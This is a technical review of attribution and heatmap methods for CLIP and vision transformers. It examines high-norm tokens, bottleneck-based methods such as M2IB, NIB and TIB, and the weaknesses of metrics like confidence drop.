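Vision transformers often give high attention to unimportant patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several models, including OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The paper studied the spots in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, where about 2% of patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens were mostly in uniform areas of background.

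These long tokens had lost much of the information about their own squares. A linear model identified a token's position in 41.7% of cases for normal tokens and 22.8% for long ones. But the long tokens contained far more information about the whole image. From a single token, a classifier recognised the type of aircraft in a photo with 79.1% accuracy if the token was long and 17.1% if it was normal. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative squares to store global information.

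A bright spot on a patch of sky may therefore correctly show that the summary token drew on that patch's token, but still be misleading about the photo, because the token's information could have come from the aircraft. This weakens the assumption that a token's score applies to its own square of the image.

Darcet and colleagues removed the high-norm patch tokens by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch of the image. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (60.1% with registers, 59.9% without).

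CLIP has a related problem that affects more than a few patches. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared each of CLIP's final patch tokens with the caption's vector. In the resulting maps, the background scored higher on average than the object named in the caption, on all five versions of CLIP and all four datasets they tested. Many of the highlighted spots in the maps also appeared when the caption was empty, so they had nothing to do with the text.

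Li and colleagues blame the last attention layers, where tokens attend to regions with unrelated content. Their method, CLIP Surgery, compares value vectors with each other instead of queries with keys, so that each token attends to similar tokens. Making this change in the last layer alone raised the average difference between object and background from −16.7 to +29.1 percentage points on one dataset.

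The final patch tokens don't affect the similarity, so CLIP wasn't trained to align them with captions, and the inverted maps don't prove that it relies on the background. CLIP Surgery's maps look right, but they come from an altered calculation. Like Grad-ECLIP's single-head maps, they need testing against the original model.

### Whether the problem persists

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that these distortions still occur, including in smaller models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments and found long tokens in the base-sized OpenCLIP. They also found bright attention spots in one version of DINOv2 where the tokens had normal lengths, so checking token lengths doesn't catch every misleading patch.

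*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics report, describes a different cause in SigLIP, an image encoder that, like CLIP's, was trained on image-text pairs. A few squares had extremely long position vectors (one had length 313, against an average of 22), and their tokens attracted so much attention that the maps were unreadable. After the team added registers and other tokens to absorb attention, the map followed the bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for.

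Removing the spots from an existing model doesn't require retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons around layer 6. Moving these neurons' activity from the patches to one extra, untrained token removed the outliers from the patches and kept ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off cut accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs this activity, but it doesn't have to be in the patches.

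Registers don't solve every problem, however. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) located the patch whose vector was most similar to the summary token's and checked whether it lay inside the box around the object. It did in 39.8% of photos for OpenCLIP's vision transformer without registers and 37.6% with them. In another test, on a ViT-B/16 classifier trained on ImageNet, they hid the patches most similar to the summary token. Accuracy didn't fall even when they hid more than half of the photo, but it fell sharply when they hid the least similar patches instead. Similarity to the summary token is not the same as attention, but the test shows that an internal measure can be a poor guide to which patches the model's predictions depend on.

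M2IB could have some of the same distortions, because its scores grow with the size of the features. At λ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, a feature with value 10 scores 0.51 nats, while a feature with value 1 scores 0.02. A background token with large features could stay bright on the map even after the mask has removed most of it.

### Cross-attention in the bottleneck

Bourigault and colleagues tried to improve M2IB by adding attention between the image and the caption. Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic (2024), in *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance*, call the result CA-M2IB. For the image map, it replaces M2IB's fixed target, the caption's vector E, with

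Ẽ = softmax(Q(Z)K(E)ᵀ / √d) V(E)

Z is the noisy layer of the image encoder. The queries come from Z and the keys and values come from the caption, so the weight given to each part of the caption depends on the image. On the text side, the roles are reversed. The fit term becomes the cosine with Ẽ, and the optimisation adjusts the parameters of Q, K and V together with the mask. Noise and compression otherwise follow M2IB, and the additions increase the parameter count by 2%.

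CLIP has no attention between image and text, so the method adds this cross-attention rather than reading it from the model. The optimisation can then raise the cosine similarity by changing the target vector instead of finding the right part of the image. In that case, the map shows what supports the modified vector, which may differ from what supports CLIP's own similarity score.

If E in the formula is CLIP's single vector for the caption, the softmax has only one item to weight and always returns 1. Ẽ would then be a learned transformation of that vector, unaffected by the image. Cross-attention can select parts of the caption only if E contains a separate vector for each token. The paper is also inconsistent about compression, penalising information about the other input in one formula and about the encoder's own input in another.

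Bourigault and colleagues compared CA-M2IB with M2IB and five other methods on web images and chest X-rays. In the table, confidence increase is the percentage of pairs whose similarity rises when only the highlighted parts remain. Higher is better for all scores, and the ± values are standard errors.

| Test | M2IB | CA-M2IB |
|---|---|---|
| Web images, confidence increase | 42.22 ± 0.19 | 46.35 ± 0.20 |
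| Web images, ROAR+ | 10.82 ± 0.86 | 12.37 ± 0.90 |
| Web captions, ROAR+ | 61.53 ± 1.13 | 64.60 ± 1.19 |
| X-ray images, confidence increase | 46.56 ± 0.71 | 48.93 ± 0.73 |
| X-ray images, ROAR+ | 39.47 ± 0.88 | 43.25 ± 0.90 |
| X-ray images, overlap with boxes (IoU) | 23.04 ± 0.15 | 25.21 ± 0.16 |

CA-M2IB beat M2IB on every score, including those not in the table. The gains are modest, and the difference in ROAR+ on web images could be chance. The evidence is stronger for X-ray images, where ROAR+ and the overlap with boxes both improved by more than the standard errors would explain. But the results don't show that attention caused the improvement, because CA-M2IB also has more parameters to fit. Replacing the cross-attention with a plain learned transformation of the caption's vector would test whether attention was the cause.

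Two methods that hide parts of the input and observe the effect did better than CA-M2IB on text. On X-ray descriptions, RISE, which averages over many random masks, had a confidence increase of 58.34, against 39.89 for CA-M2IB. Bourigault and colleagues attribute this to the texts being short enough for such methods to try every possible mask. They also suggest that cross-attention helps mainly with specialised vocabulary and that M2IB may be the better choice for common words.

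## Removing the noise: the narrowing bottleneck

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, ICLR 2025) proposes NIB, a bottleneck method for CLIP designed so that its maps depend on neither random noise nor β. NIB still restricts what passes through one layer, but it does so without noise, a fitted mask or optimisation. It computes a sum of gradients, with the same formula as integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer.

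### Complaints about earlier bottlenecks

Zhu and colleagues make four criticisms of IBA and M2IB. The results are random, because both methods draw noise while optimising the mask and can produce a different mask each time. The results also depend on β. The scores can't be negative, because they are KL divergences. Finally, the scores reflect the target only indirectly, because M2IB uses the similarity to find a mask but then scores each patch by the information the mask lets through. If one patch transmits 300 nats and another 100, the first didn't necessarily raise the similarity three times as much.

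The randomness seems to matter least. Zhu and colleagues list M2IB's average scores in two tables, apparently from separate runs at β = 0.1 on two of their three datasets, and the averages differ by less than 4%. Individual maps may well vary more. Increasing the number of noisy copies of each photo would reduce the randomness further, but wouldn't give M2IB negative scores or express its scores in units of similarity.

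### From a noisy layer to a sum of slopes

NIB starts from a simpler bottleneck. If z_ic is feature c of patch i, the noisy feature is

z̃_ic = λz_ic + ε

where ε is normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ². M2IB fits a separate λ for every feature. NIB uses one λ for the whole layer and moves it from 0, where the bottleneck is closed, to 1, where it is open. At λ = 1/4, for example, two features with values 8 and 6 become 2 and 1.5.

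Zhu and colleagues justify the procedure with three theorems. Theorem 1 states that a higher λ lets more information through. Like IBA, they measure this with an upper bound, which here is the average over photos of

λ²‖z‖² / (2σ²)

in nats, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared features. The bound is zero at λ = 0 and rises with λ. The exact mutual information rises too. As Huang and colleagues point out, this is a standard Gaussian channel, a signal with added noise of fixed strength.

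Theorem 2 extends the result to the limit σ² → 0, where the noise disappears, leaving z̃ = λz. The table shows the effect, in nats, on one normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1.

| σ² | Bound, λ = 0.5 | Exact, λ = 0.5 | Bound, λ = 1 | Exact, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 1.63 | 50 | 2.31 |
| 0.0001 | 1,250 | 3.91 | 5,000 | 4.61 |

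As the noise shrinks, all four amounts grow without bound, so comparing their sizes in the limit is meaningless. The proof in the appendix lets the two values of λ approach each other, which is a different limit from the one in the theorem.

Without noise, a nonzero λ doesn't restrict the information, since dividing λz by λ recovers z exactly. Wen and colleagues list invariance under reversible changes of scale as a basic property of mutual information. The layer therefore carries as much information at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1, and loses all of it only at λ = 0.

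Theorem 3 still holds despite this problem because it is ordinary calculus. Each feature's effect on the target, added up over all features as λ goes from 0 to 1, gives the total change in the target. Zhu and colleagues write the target as the mutual information between the layer and the caption, then replace it with the cosine, as Wang and colleagues did. This replacement is necessary because mutual information, unlike the cosine, has no derivative with respect to one feature of one photo.

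Let S(h) be the similarity when the chosen layer has features h and the caption is fixed. The score for patch i is then

Aᵢ = Σ_c ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂z̃_ic) (∂z̃_ic/∂λ) dλ

with the first slope measured at λz. In practice, Zhu and colleagues approximate the integral with 10 steps.

### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

Without noise, z̃_ic is λz_ic, so its slope with respect to λ is z_ic. This is a constant and can move outside the integral:

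Aᵢ = Σ_c z_ic ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂z_ic dλ

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, give a formula for "hidden integrated gradients", which treats a hidden layer as if it were the input. For a hidden unit j with activation hⱼ and baseline h′ⱼ, the score is

(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂y(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hⱼ dα

where y is the output. Setting the baseline to zero and replacing y, h and α with S, z and λ gives the score of one feature in NIB. Adding up the features of a patch gives Aᵢ. Melander and colleagues credit this version of integrated gradients to Lucas et al. (2022), who combined it with Grad-CAM three years before NIB appeared.

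Zhu and colleagues cite integrated gradients for its axioms but don't state the equivalence. Huang and colleagues come closest by describing NIB as attribution through "path integration" from a closed bottleneck to an open one. The equivalence is therefore a derivation from the published formula rather than an established finding, but checking it takes only one substitution.

Researchers had used integrated gradients on hidden layers since 2018. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced conductance, which moves the input from a black image to the photo and measures how much of the change in output flows through each hidden neuron. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that this equals integrated gradients along the path the hidden layer follows as the photo brightens. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats conductance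 the same way, splitting the network into a first half that computes the hidden layer and a second half that takes it as input. The hidden layer's path is usually curved, while NIB's is a straight line from zero.

The path can change the scores. Suppose S = snout × collar and both features rise from 0 to 1. On a straight path, each gets 1/2. If the collar feature responds later as the photo brightens, so that collar = snout², the snout gets 1/3 and the collar 2/3. The total is 1 either way. One advantage of the curved path is that each point on it comes from an actual image, even if a dimmed one.

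Like M2IB, NIB can violate implementation invariance because it computes its scores from a hidden layer, although Zhu and colleagues say the chain rule guarantees this axiom. Suppose one network stores a feature as 0.3 and adds it to the similarity, while another stores it as 1.3 and subtracts 1 before adding it. The two networks give the same similarity for every photo, but NIB scores the feature 0.3 in the first and 1.3 in the second.

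### What remains of the bottleneck

NIB's scores add up to S(z) − S(0), which is a change in cosine similarity rather than an amount of information. S(0) is the caption's similarity to the vector the encoder returns when every feature in the layer is zero, which may never happen with a real photo. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero, but that isn't guaranteed here. Part of the change is attributed to the summary token, which has no square on the map, so the 49 visible scores may not add up to S(z) − S(0).

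IBA and M2IB look for a small region that is enough to preserve the output. NIB doesn't, so it can split credit between two dogs where IBA or M2IB might drop one, but it lacks their guarantee that a region with zero bits was unnecessary. NIB shrinks all the patches together, so CLIP never processes the dog without the cat. An NIB score of zero may mean that a patch had no effect, or that its positive and negative features cancelled out.

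Shrinking the features also changes the magnitude of the next layer's input, whereas IBA's noise preserves it. CLIP's transformer does rescale its inputs, but this cancels the shrinking. Before every attention step, it normalises each token by subtracting the mean of the token's features and dividing by their standard deviation. A token with just two features, 8 and 6, becomes 1 and −1. At λ = 1/4 the features are 2 and 1.5, which also become 1 and −1. The next attention step therefore receives the same input at λ = 1/4 as at λ = 1.

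λ still has some effect, because a skip connection carries the shrunken token past the attention step. This changes the balance between the token's old content and what the later layers add. But what the summary token takes from a patch in that first attention step stays the same until λ is almost exactly zero, where a small constant in the normalisation formula starts to matter. Ten evenly spaced values of λ would probably not measure this sudden change accurately, and the patch scores could then leave out much of what CLIP takes from the patches. Comparing the sum of all the scores with S(z) − S(0) would reveal the size of the error. The ablations in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory* use other measures.

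### The cat as evidence against the dog

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their complaint about negative evidence with a photo of a dog and a cat. When the dog is the target, M2IB's map still highlights the cat's face, while NIB's map leaves it out. They attribute the highlight on the cat to the KL divergence.

That can't be the whole explanation. If the cat lowers the similarity, an ideal M2IB mask would close over it, and the cat would score about zero (at σ² = 1). If the cat is bright in M2IB's map, there are at least two possible explanations, and a single photo isn't enough to choose between them. The mask may have stayed partly open there, perhaps because the optimisation stopped too early. Or CLIP may respond to the cat's face in a way that supports "dog", in which case M2IB's map is the more faithful one.

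NIB, like integrated gradients on pixels, can give the cat a negative score. But Zhu and colleagues say their map excludes negative features, so the cat looks the same as an irrelevant patch of wall. Showing negative scores in a second colour would avoid this.

There is some evidence that strongly active features can count against a class. In a ViT-B classifier, Melander and colleagues removed groups of token features whose activity correlated with a class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt other classes more than the class itself. They suggest that some of these features represent a class while suppressing it, much as inhibitory neurons do. M2IB tends to give large features high scores, so it could highlight a patch that lowers the similarity.

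NIB can still hide negative evidence when it adds up the 768 features of a patch. If a patch contains part of the dog and part of the cat, contributions of +0.05 and −0.05 give a total of 0, the same as for a patch of blank wall. Melander and colleagues avoid a similar problem in convolutional networks by separating positive from negative contributions before summing over positions. In early layers of ResNet-50, the positive and negative contributions were strongly correlated within a channel, so much of the effect would otherwise cancel.

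Removing a patch with a negative score and checking whether the similarity rises would test that score directly. NIB is evaluated using confidence drop and confidence increase, which compare the original similarity with the similarity when only the highlighted parts remain. Both measures remove negative patches together with irrelevant ones, so they can't show whether NIB distinguishes between them.

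### Layers and steps still matter

NIB still has two hyperparameters, the layer and the number of steps, although Zhu and colleagues claim that it eliminates the dependence on hyperparameters. The table shows their results for confidence drop (lower is better) with 10 steps.

| Layer | Photos: Conceptual Captions | Photos: ImageNet | Photos: Flickr8k | Text: Conceptual Captions | Text: ImageNet | Text: Flickr8k |
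|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 2.37 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

For text, the choice of layer matters a great deal. On ImageNet, the drop is 2.37 at layer 3 and 0.42 at layer 9, and at layer 5 it is more than eight times as high as at layer 9. M2IB's text drop on ImageNet varied less than fourfold when β changed from 0.01 to 0.9.

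Photos show the opposite pattern. Of the eight layers tested (2 to 9), layer 9 had the highest image drop on Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k and the second highest on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues still recommend layer 9 in general because they give more weight to the text results. The formula doesn't require the same layer in both encoders, so an earlier layer for photos and a later one for text might work better. Layer 9 may not be the best for text either, since the text drop was still falling at that layer and they tested no later ones. CoIBA, from Hong and colleagues, deals with the choice of layer by sharing one mask across several layers, but NIB has no mask to share.

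The number of steps should matter only for numerical accuracy. As it increases, the sum should approach the integral and the scores should settle. For photos from Conceptual Captions they do, with a drop between 0.94 and 0.96 for anything from 3 to 20 steps. For text they don't:

| Steps | Conceptual Captions | ImageNet | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
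| 15 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

In the figures Zhu and colleagues report, going from 5 to 20 steps more than doubles the text drop on Conceptual Captions. A lower drop is better, but they describe the change as a slight improvement. On ImageNet and Flickr8k, the text drop is lower with 5 steps than with 10, although they write that 10 gives the best image and text drops on both.

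Either the sum hasn't converged by 20 steps, or computing the integral more accurately produces worse text maps. Either way, users have to tune the number of steps. The released code may also differ from the formula, because Zhu and colleagues describe the steps as "updates" to the feature maps, which sounds more like an optimisation than a sum.

On the ImageNet photos, the image drop is 0.90 with 10 steps, but between 0.94 and 0.97 with each of the seven other step counts tested. NIB has no random noise that could cause such a dip, so the 10-step run may have used different photos or different code. The NIB paper also uses the 0.90 figure to compare NIB with other methods.

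## When the caption does not match the image

M2IB uses the caption as its target even when the caption doesn't describe the photo. Suppose the photo shows a dog on a sofa and the caption is "a plate of pasta". The similarity is 0.12 when noise replaces every patch and 0.15 when the mask keeps the sofa, but keeping the sofa adds a compression penalty of 0.01. The best mask therefore keeps the sofa, with a score of 0.14 against 0.12, and the map marks the sofa as the explanation for "pasta". Huang and colleagues call this a forced explanation.

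The sofa contributes very little here, but readers may not realize this because researchers often rescale each map separately before showing it. Li and colleagues, for example, rescale CLIP's similarity maps so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. The sofa then looks as bright for "a plate of pasta" as the dog does for "a dog".

The problem is older than CLIP. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from an image classifier, where the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were essentially the same.

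### Maps of absent objects

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, measured how often this happens with gradient and attention methods. For each of 4,276 ImageNet photos with outlined objects, they made one map for the object in the photo and one for an object that wasn't there, then compared both maps with the outline of the visible object. With Chefer's method on CLIP, the overlap was 48.7 for the object that was present and 44.9 for the absent one. On SigLIP, the overlaps were 37.7 and 36.7, so the map hardly depended on the text. Grad-CAM on CLIP distinguished the two better, at 44.7 and 33.8.

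They trace the problem to CLIP's text vectors, which are far from independent. Over all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the cosine between the text vectors averaged 0.59 and never fell below 0.09. If a map depends linearly on the text vector, then

map("cat") = cos θ × map("dog") + remainder

where θ is the angle between the two text vectors. Part of the dog's map therefore reappears in the map for "cat", unless the remainder cancels it. This is probably only part of the cause. The correlation between the cosine of two names and the strength of the map for the absent one was 0.35 for Grad-CAM and 0.18 for Chefer's method, which isn't strictly linear.

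Their remedy removes from the text vector whatever it shares with a list of related concepts, such as look-alikes and objects from the same scenes. With a list written by a language model, the overlap for present objects rose from 48.2 to 51.6, averaged over nine combinations of method and model. For absent objects it stayed at about 40, so the remedy mostly improved the correct maps and did little to remove the false ones. The new map also explains the similarity to an altered text vector rather than the score CLIP gave.

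A map that highlights a dog for the caption "a cat" may be correct, since a faithful map has to mark the dog if hiding it lowers the image's similarity with the caption. But the map is not evidence that CLIP detected a cat.

### Mismatched pairs as contamination

Huang and colleagues locate the problem in the bottleneck objective. They assume that a share φ of all image-caption pairs is aligned and that the rest are misaligned in various ways. A hidden variable S records which kind a pair is. They then split the fit term into three parts:

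I(Z;Y) = φ I_A(Z;Y) + (1 − φ) I_M(Z;Y) + I(Z;Y;S)

Here Z is the noisy layer, Y is the caption, and S is the hidden alignment state. I_A is the information within aligned pairs, and I_M is the information within misaligned pairs, which the paper calls contamination. I(Z;Y;S) is the dependence on S, defined as I(Z;Y) minus the average information between Z and Y once S is known. The equation is therefore true by definition for any way of sorting pairs into groups.

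Suppose every photo shows either a dog or a cat, equally often, and let Z be the animal shown. In 80% of pairs, the caption names the right animal. The table shows two possibilities for the other 20%, with values in bits.

| Misaligned captions | Aligned part | Contamination | Dependence on S | I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an animal at random | 0.80 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| Always name the wrong animal | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.72 | 0.28 |

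Captions that are consistently wrong add contamination. Random captions carry no information about the photo, so they don't contaminate, but they still lower the total because nobody knows which image-caption pairs to trust.

In both rows, Z still scores best on the objective by recording the animal, so contamination doesn't always change which information the objective favours. It would if the misaligned captions depended on something else in the photo. For example, if shop photos with a logo often had the caption "free shipping", the objective would reward keeping the logo.

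The evidence that real data form such a mixture is modest. Huang and colleagues fitted bell curves to the similarity scores of sampled pairs, and the best fit for Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k needed only one or two curves. They reply that different kinds of misalignment can overlap when each pair is represented by a single number. That is possible, but then this test could hardly have counted against the assumption.

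### From a dataset to one pair

The argument concerns a representation fitted to a whole dataset, whereas M2IB fits a separate mask to each image-caption pair. Wang and colleagues write their objective as an average over N pairs, but because no two pairs share a mask, it splits into N separate problems. A bad caption on one photo therefore can't affect the map of another. One pair could affect another's map in a method with shared parameters, such as the Readout Bottleneck, which Schulz and colleagues trained on the entire training set.

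For a single image-caption pair, S has one value, so there is no mixture to split. Even without the theorem, M2IB's objective is enough to force an explanation, because it rewards any increase in the cosine similarity and provides no way to indicate that the caption doesn't fit.

### A variance for each pair

TIB tries to supply this option by estimating how reliable each pair is. It keeps M2IB's mask and adds a small network that reads the same layer and returns one positive number, the predicted variance σ². For one pair, TIB minimises

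J = (d/2) ln σ² − ℓ/σ² + βD

where d is the length of the caption's vector (512 in ViT-B/32), ℓ measures how well the noisy layer predicts that vector, and D is the compression term. A high σ² weakens the fit term relative to compression, as a higher β for that pair would. The logarithm is there to stop σ² from growing without limit.

Whether σ² settles at a sensible value depends on the sign of ℓ. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues derive it from a normal distribution as a negative squared distance. For vectors of length 1 this gives ℓ = cos − 1, which is never positive. Leaving the compression term aside, the best variance is then

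σ² = 2(1 − cos)/d

According to the appendix, ℓ can also be another similarity, such as one based on the cosine, without changing the derivation. But if ℓ is the plain cosine and is positive, both ln σ² and −ℓ/σ² fall without limit as σ² approaches 0, so the variance would collapse and the fit term would become infinitely strong. M2IB can drop the constant −1 without affecting the mask, but TIB has to keep it because TIB divides the constant by a variance that it also optimises.

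Even with the right sign, the formula is only weakly sensitive to similarity. A cosine of 0.30 gives σ² = 0.0027, and a cosine of 0.15 gives σ² = 0.0033. Halving the similarity thus reduces the weight of the fit term by only 18%, because both cosines are far from 1.

TIB weakens this response further with a technique from *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that when networks predict both a value and its variance, dividing errors by the variance gives little weight to whatever the networks have not yet learned. One network failed to fit a simple sine wave after 10 million updates, while ordinary squared error needed 100,000. The paper's solution multiplies the loss by σ^(2α) but treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients (the "stop-gradient"). In TIB, the factor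 applies to the first two terms of J, so the fit term's weight in the mask's gradient becomes 1/σ^(2(1−α)). The weighting is unchanged at α = 0 and disappears at α = 1. A high α works against TIB's purpose, because TIB is meant to give little weight to unreliable pairs, whereas the technique was designed to restore weight to difficult examples.

### The same variance as noise

TIB also uses σ as the noise level in the layer, whereas M2IB uses one fixed setting for all pairs. A less reliable pair therefore gets more noise wherever the mask is closed. But the derivation does not justify giving the noise in an internal layer the same size as the error in predicting a caption vector. The entries of a 512-entry vector of length 1 have an average square of about 0.002, so a variance of 0.003 is large for such a vector. Noise with the same variance hides almost nothing in a feature with a value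 around 1.

The compression term also affects σ². If TIB keeps M2IB's reference distribution, with variance 1, the penalty for a closed mask is smallest when σ² = 1. Summed over the layer's 38,400 features at β = 0.1 and α = 0, the penalty would keep σ² near 0.87 whether the cosine is 0.15 or 0.30. If the penalty is instead averaged over features, its effect is negligible and σ² stays near 0.003. So the variance would either not depend on the caption or be too small to produce enough noise, at least if the optimisation ran to the end.

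Huang and colleagues fit the mask and the variance network together, using five noisy copies of the input and ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.01, a hundredth of M2IB's. The optimization probably stops before it converges, so the result may depend on the starting values.

The variance network for an image map takes only the photo as input, yet Huang and colleagues report different variances for different captions of the same photos. This is possible only if the network's weights are fitted anew for each image-caption pair, which matches their description of the training. σ² is therefore another number fitted to the pair, not a learned ability to recognise mismatched pairs, and in the formula above it depends only on the cosine that the mask achieves.

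### What the variance detects

To test the variance, Huang and colleagues took captions from Flickr8k and RefCOCO and made two altered versions of each. One leaves out one to three details. The other, called perturbed, replaces one detail with a synonym or another detail from the same category. Predicted variance was higher for the misaligned pairs than for the aligned ones.

These mismatches are mild, and some captions remain true, as when "a dog on a red sofa" is shortened to "a dog" or a word is replaced with a synonym. The captions therefore test TIB on texts that are nearly right, not on unrelated ones like the pasta caption. For completely mismatched pairs, the paper shows example maps in which TIB suppresses the highlights.

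A high variance could also mean that a correct caption is hard to match to its image. A language model rewrote captions from Conceptual Captions to be vaguer but still true, turning "A busy bus station" into a description of travellers waiting and boarding at a transit hub. With more optimisation steps, the variance of these pairs fell substantially, while that of perturbed pairs stayed high. Larger models also gave the difficult but correct captions lower variance. This suggests that longer optimisation or a larger model can help tell the two cases apart, but a high variance after a single short run remains ambiguous.

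Another test ranked pairs by predicted variance and calculated the average attribution error among the most reliable 20%, 40% and so on. TIB's ranking came close to an ideal one based on the true errors, and clearly beat a random order and a ranking by group averages for each type of caption change. The comparison lacks the most obvious competitor, CLIP's own similarity score, which Huang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper as a stand-in for alignment. If that score ranked the pairs equally well, users could set a threshold on it and wouldn't need the variance network.

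The ablations test whether the variance improves the maps themselves. The table gives the change in confidence increase, in percentage points, relative to the full method.

| Change to TIB | Aligned | Details removed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variance | −3.62 | −4.44 | −4.74 |
| Fixed variance | −4.19 | −3.79 | −4.05 |
| Inverted variance | −3.41 | −8.17 | −8.40 |
| No stop-gradient | −0.60 | −1.44 | −1.50 |
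| No penalty on high variance | −1.86 | −4.96 | −3.99 |

Inverting the learned variance, so that unreliable pairs count as reliable, lowered scores by 8.40 points on perturbed captions and 3.41 on aligned ones. The variance therefore carries information about the mismatch. But holding the variance constant lowered scores slightly more on aligned captions than on perturbed ones. Much of TIB's benefit may come from adjusting the noise and the effective β to each pair, which also helps with aligned captions. TIB's scores stayed close to their best as β varied from 0.0001 to 0.1, which fits this explanation.

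Confidence increase is a strange measure for perturbed captions, because a map scores higher when the regions it highlights raise the similarity with the wrong text. The measure also depends on which regions rank highest, so making the whole map ten times fainter wouldn't change the score. Nor would it change the overlap with outlined objects, because Huang and colleagues rescale each map to between 0 and 1 before measuring it. The numbers show that TIB ranks regions better, but the evidence that it suppresses forced explanations comes from the example maps.

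### When CLIP scores the wrong caption highly

If TIB works as intended, a faint map may mean that the caption is wrong or that the match is difficult. Because TIB uses one variance per image-caption pair, it also can't show which part of the caption is wrong. If a photo of a dog alone is captioned "a dog with a snowboard", a higher variance weakens the fit for the whole pair, so the dog could fade along with the missing snowboard. Signed scores for individual words, such as CLIP4DM's, suit this problem better.

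A bright map doesn't show that the caption is right, either. TIB sets the variance σ² from CLIP's cosine similarity, so a wrong caption with a cosine of 0.30 gets the same variance as a correct caption with that cosine.

This is an advantage for someone investigating those mistakes, because a wrong caption with a high score especially needs explaining. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* compares maps for several prompts on the same image to see why CLIP attaches colours and shapes to the wrong objects. A method that faded the map for every wrong prompt would remove the evidence needed for this comparison. A map of the difference between the two captions' scores, which integrated gradients can provide, more directly addresses why CLIP preferred the wrong caption to the right one.

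## How heatmaps are scored

Researchers don't know in advance which regions of a photo CLIP used, so they can't check a heatmap against the right answer. They rely on indirect tests, such as hiding parts of the input, retraining the model, comparing the map with a human-drawn box, or scrambling the model's weights. A bad map can score well on any of these tests, sometimes very easily.

### Keeping only the highlighted parts

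Confidence drop and confidence increase compare the similarity before and after hiding everything the map doesn't highlight. If oᵢ is the original similarity of pair i and sᵢ is the similarity after hiding, then over N pairs

confidence drop = (1/N) Σ max(0, oᵢ − sᵢ)

confidence increase = share of pairs with sᵢ > oᵢ

A good map should have a low drop, because the highlighted parts are enough to preserve the similarity. It should also have a high increase, because hiding irrelevant parts removes noise. If one pair rises from 0.27 to 0.29 and another falls from 0.30 to 0.24, the drop is 0.03 and the increase is 50%.

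For photos, Wang and colleagues multiply each pixel by its score in the map, so a pixel with a score of 0.5 keeps half its value. For captions, they keep the highest-scoring half of the tokens and replace the rest with padding.

The simplest way to get a perfect confidence drop is to give every pixel a score of 1. This keeps the whole photo, so the similarity doesn't change and the drop is 0. The confidence increase is also 0, which is the worst possible value. The drop alone therefore favours broad maps, and the increase has to correct for this, but it counts any rise, however small. The table shows three invented maps for a photo with an original similarity of 0.27.

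| Map | Similarity after hiding | Drop | Counts as an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.2700 | 0 | No |
| 1 everywhere except one corner pixel | 0.2701 | 0 | Yes |
| The dog only | 0.2600 | 0.01 | No |

The map of the dog is the only one that gives any information about the photo, and it has the worst drop. If blackening one corner pixel raises the similarity about as often as it lowers it, the second map would have a confidence increase near 50% and a drop near 0 over a large set of photos. M2IB's confidence increase on web images was 41.55%. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues includes such a map as a baseline, although it would show how meaningful a given score is.

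Multiplying the photo by the map also makes the results depend on the map's contrast. Taking the square root of every pixel's score keeps the pixels in the same order but raises 0.25 to 0.5, so more of the photo remains visible. Insertion and deletion, which Hong and colleagues used for CoIBA, by contrast use only the order of the pixels, so two maps with the same order get the same result even if one shows a sharp spot and the other a broad haze. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) begins its critique of insertion and deletion with how they treat the pixel scores.

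Using the cosine as the confidence also obscures changes in which caption CLIP scores highest. Suppose the photo scores 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of a cat", and after part of the photo is hidden, the scores are 0.26 and 0.27. The confidence drop for the dog caption is only 0.01, but the cat caption now scores higher.

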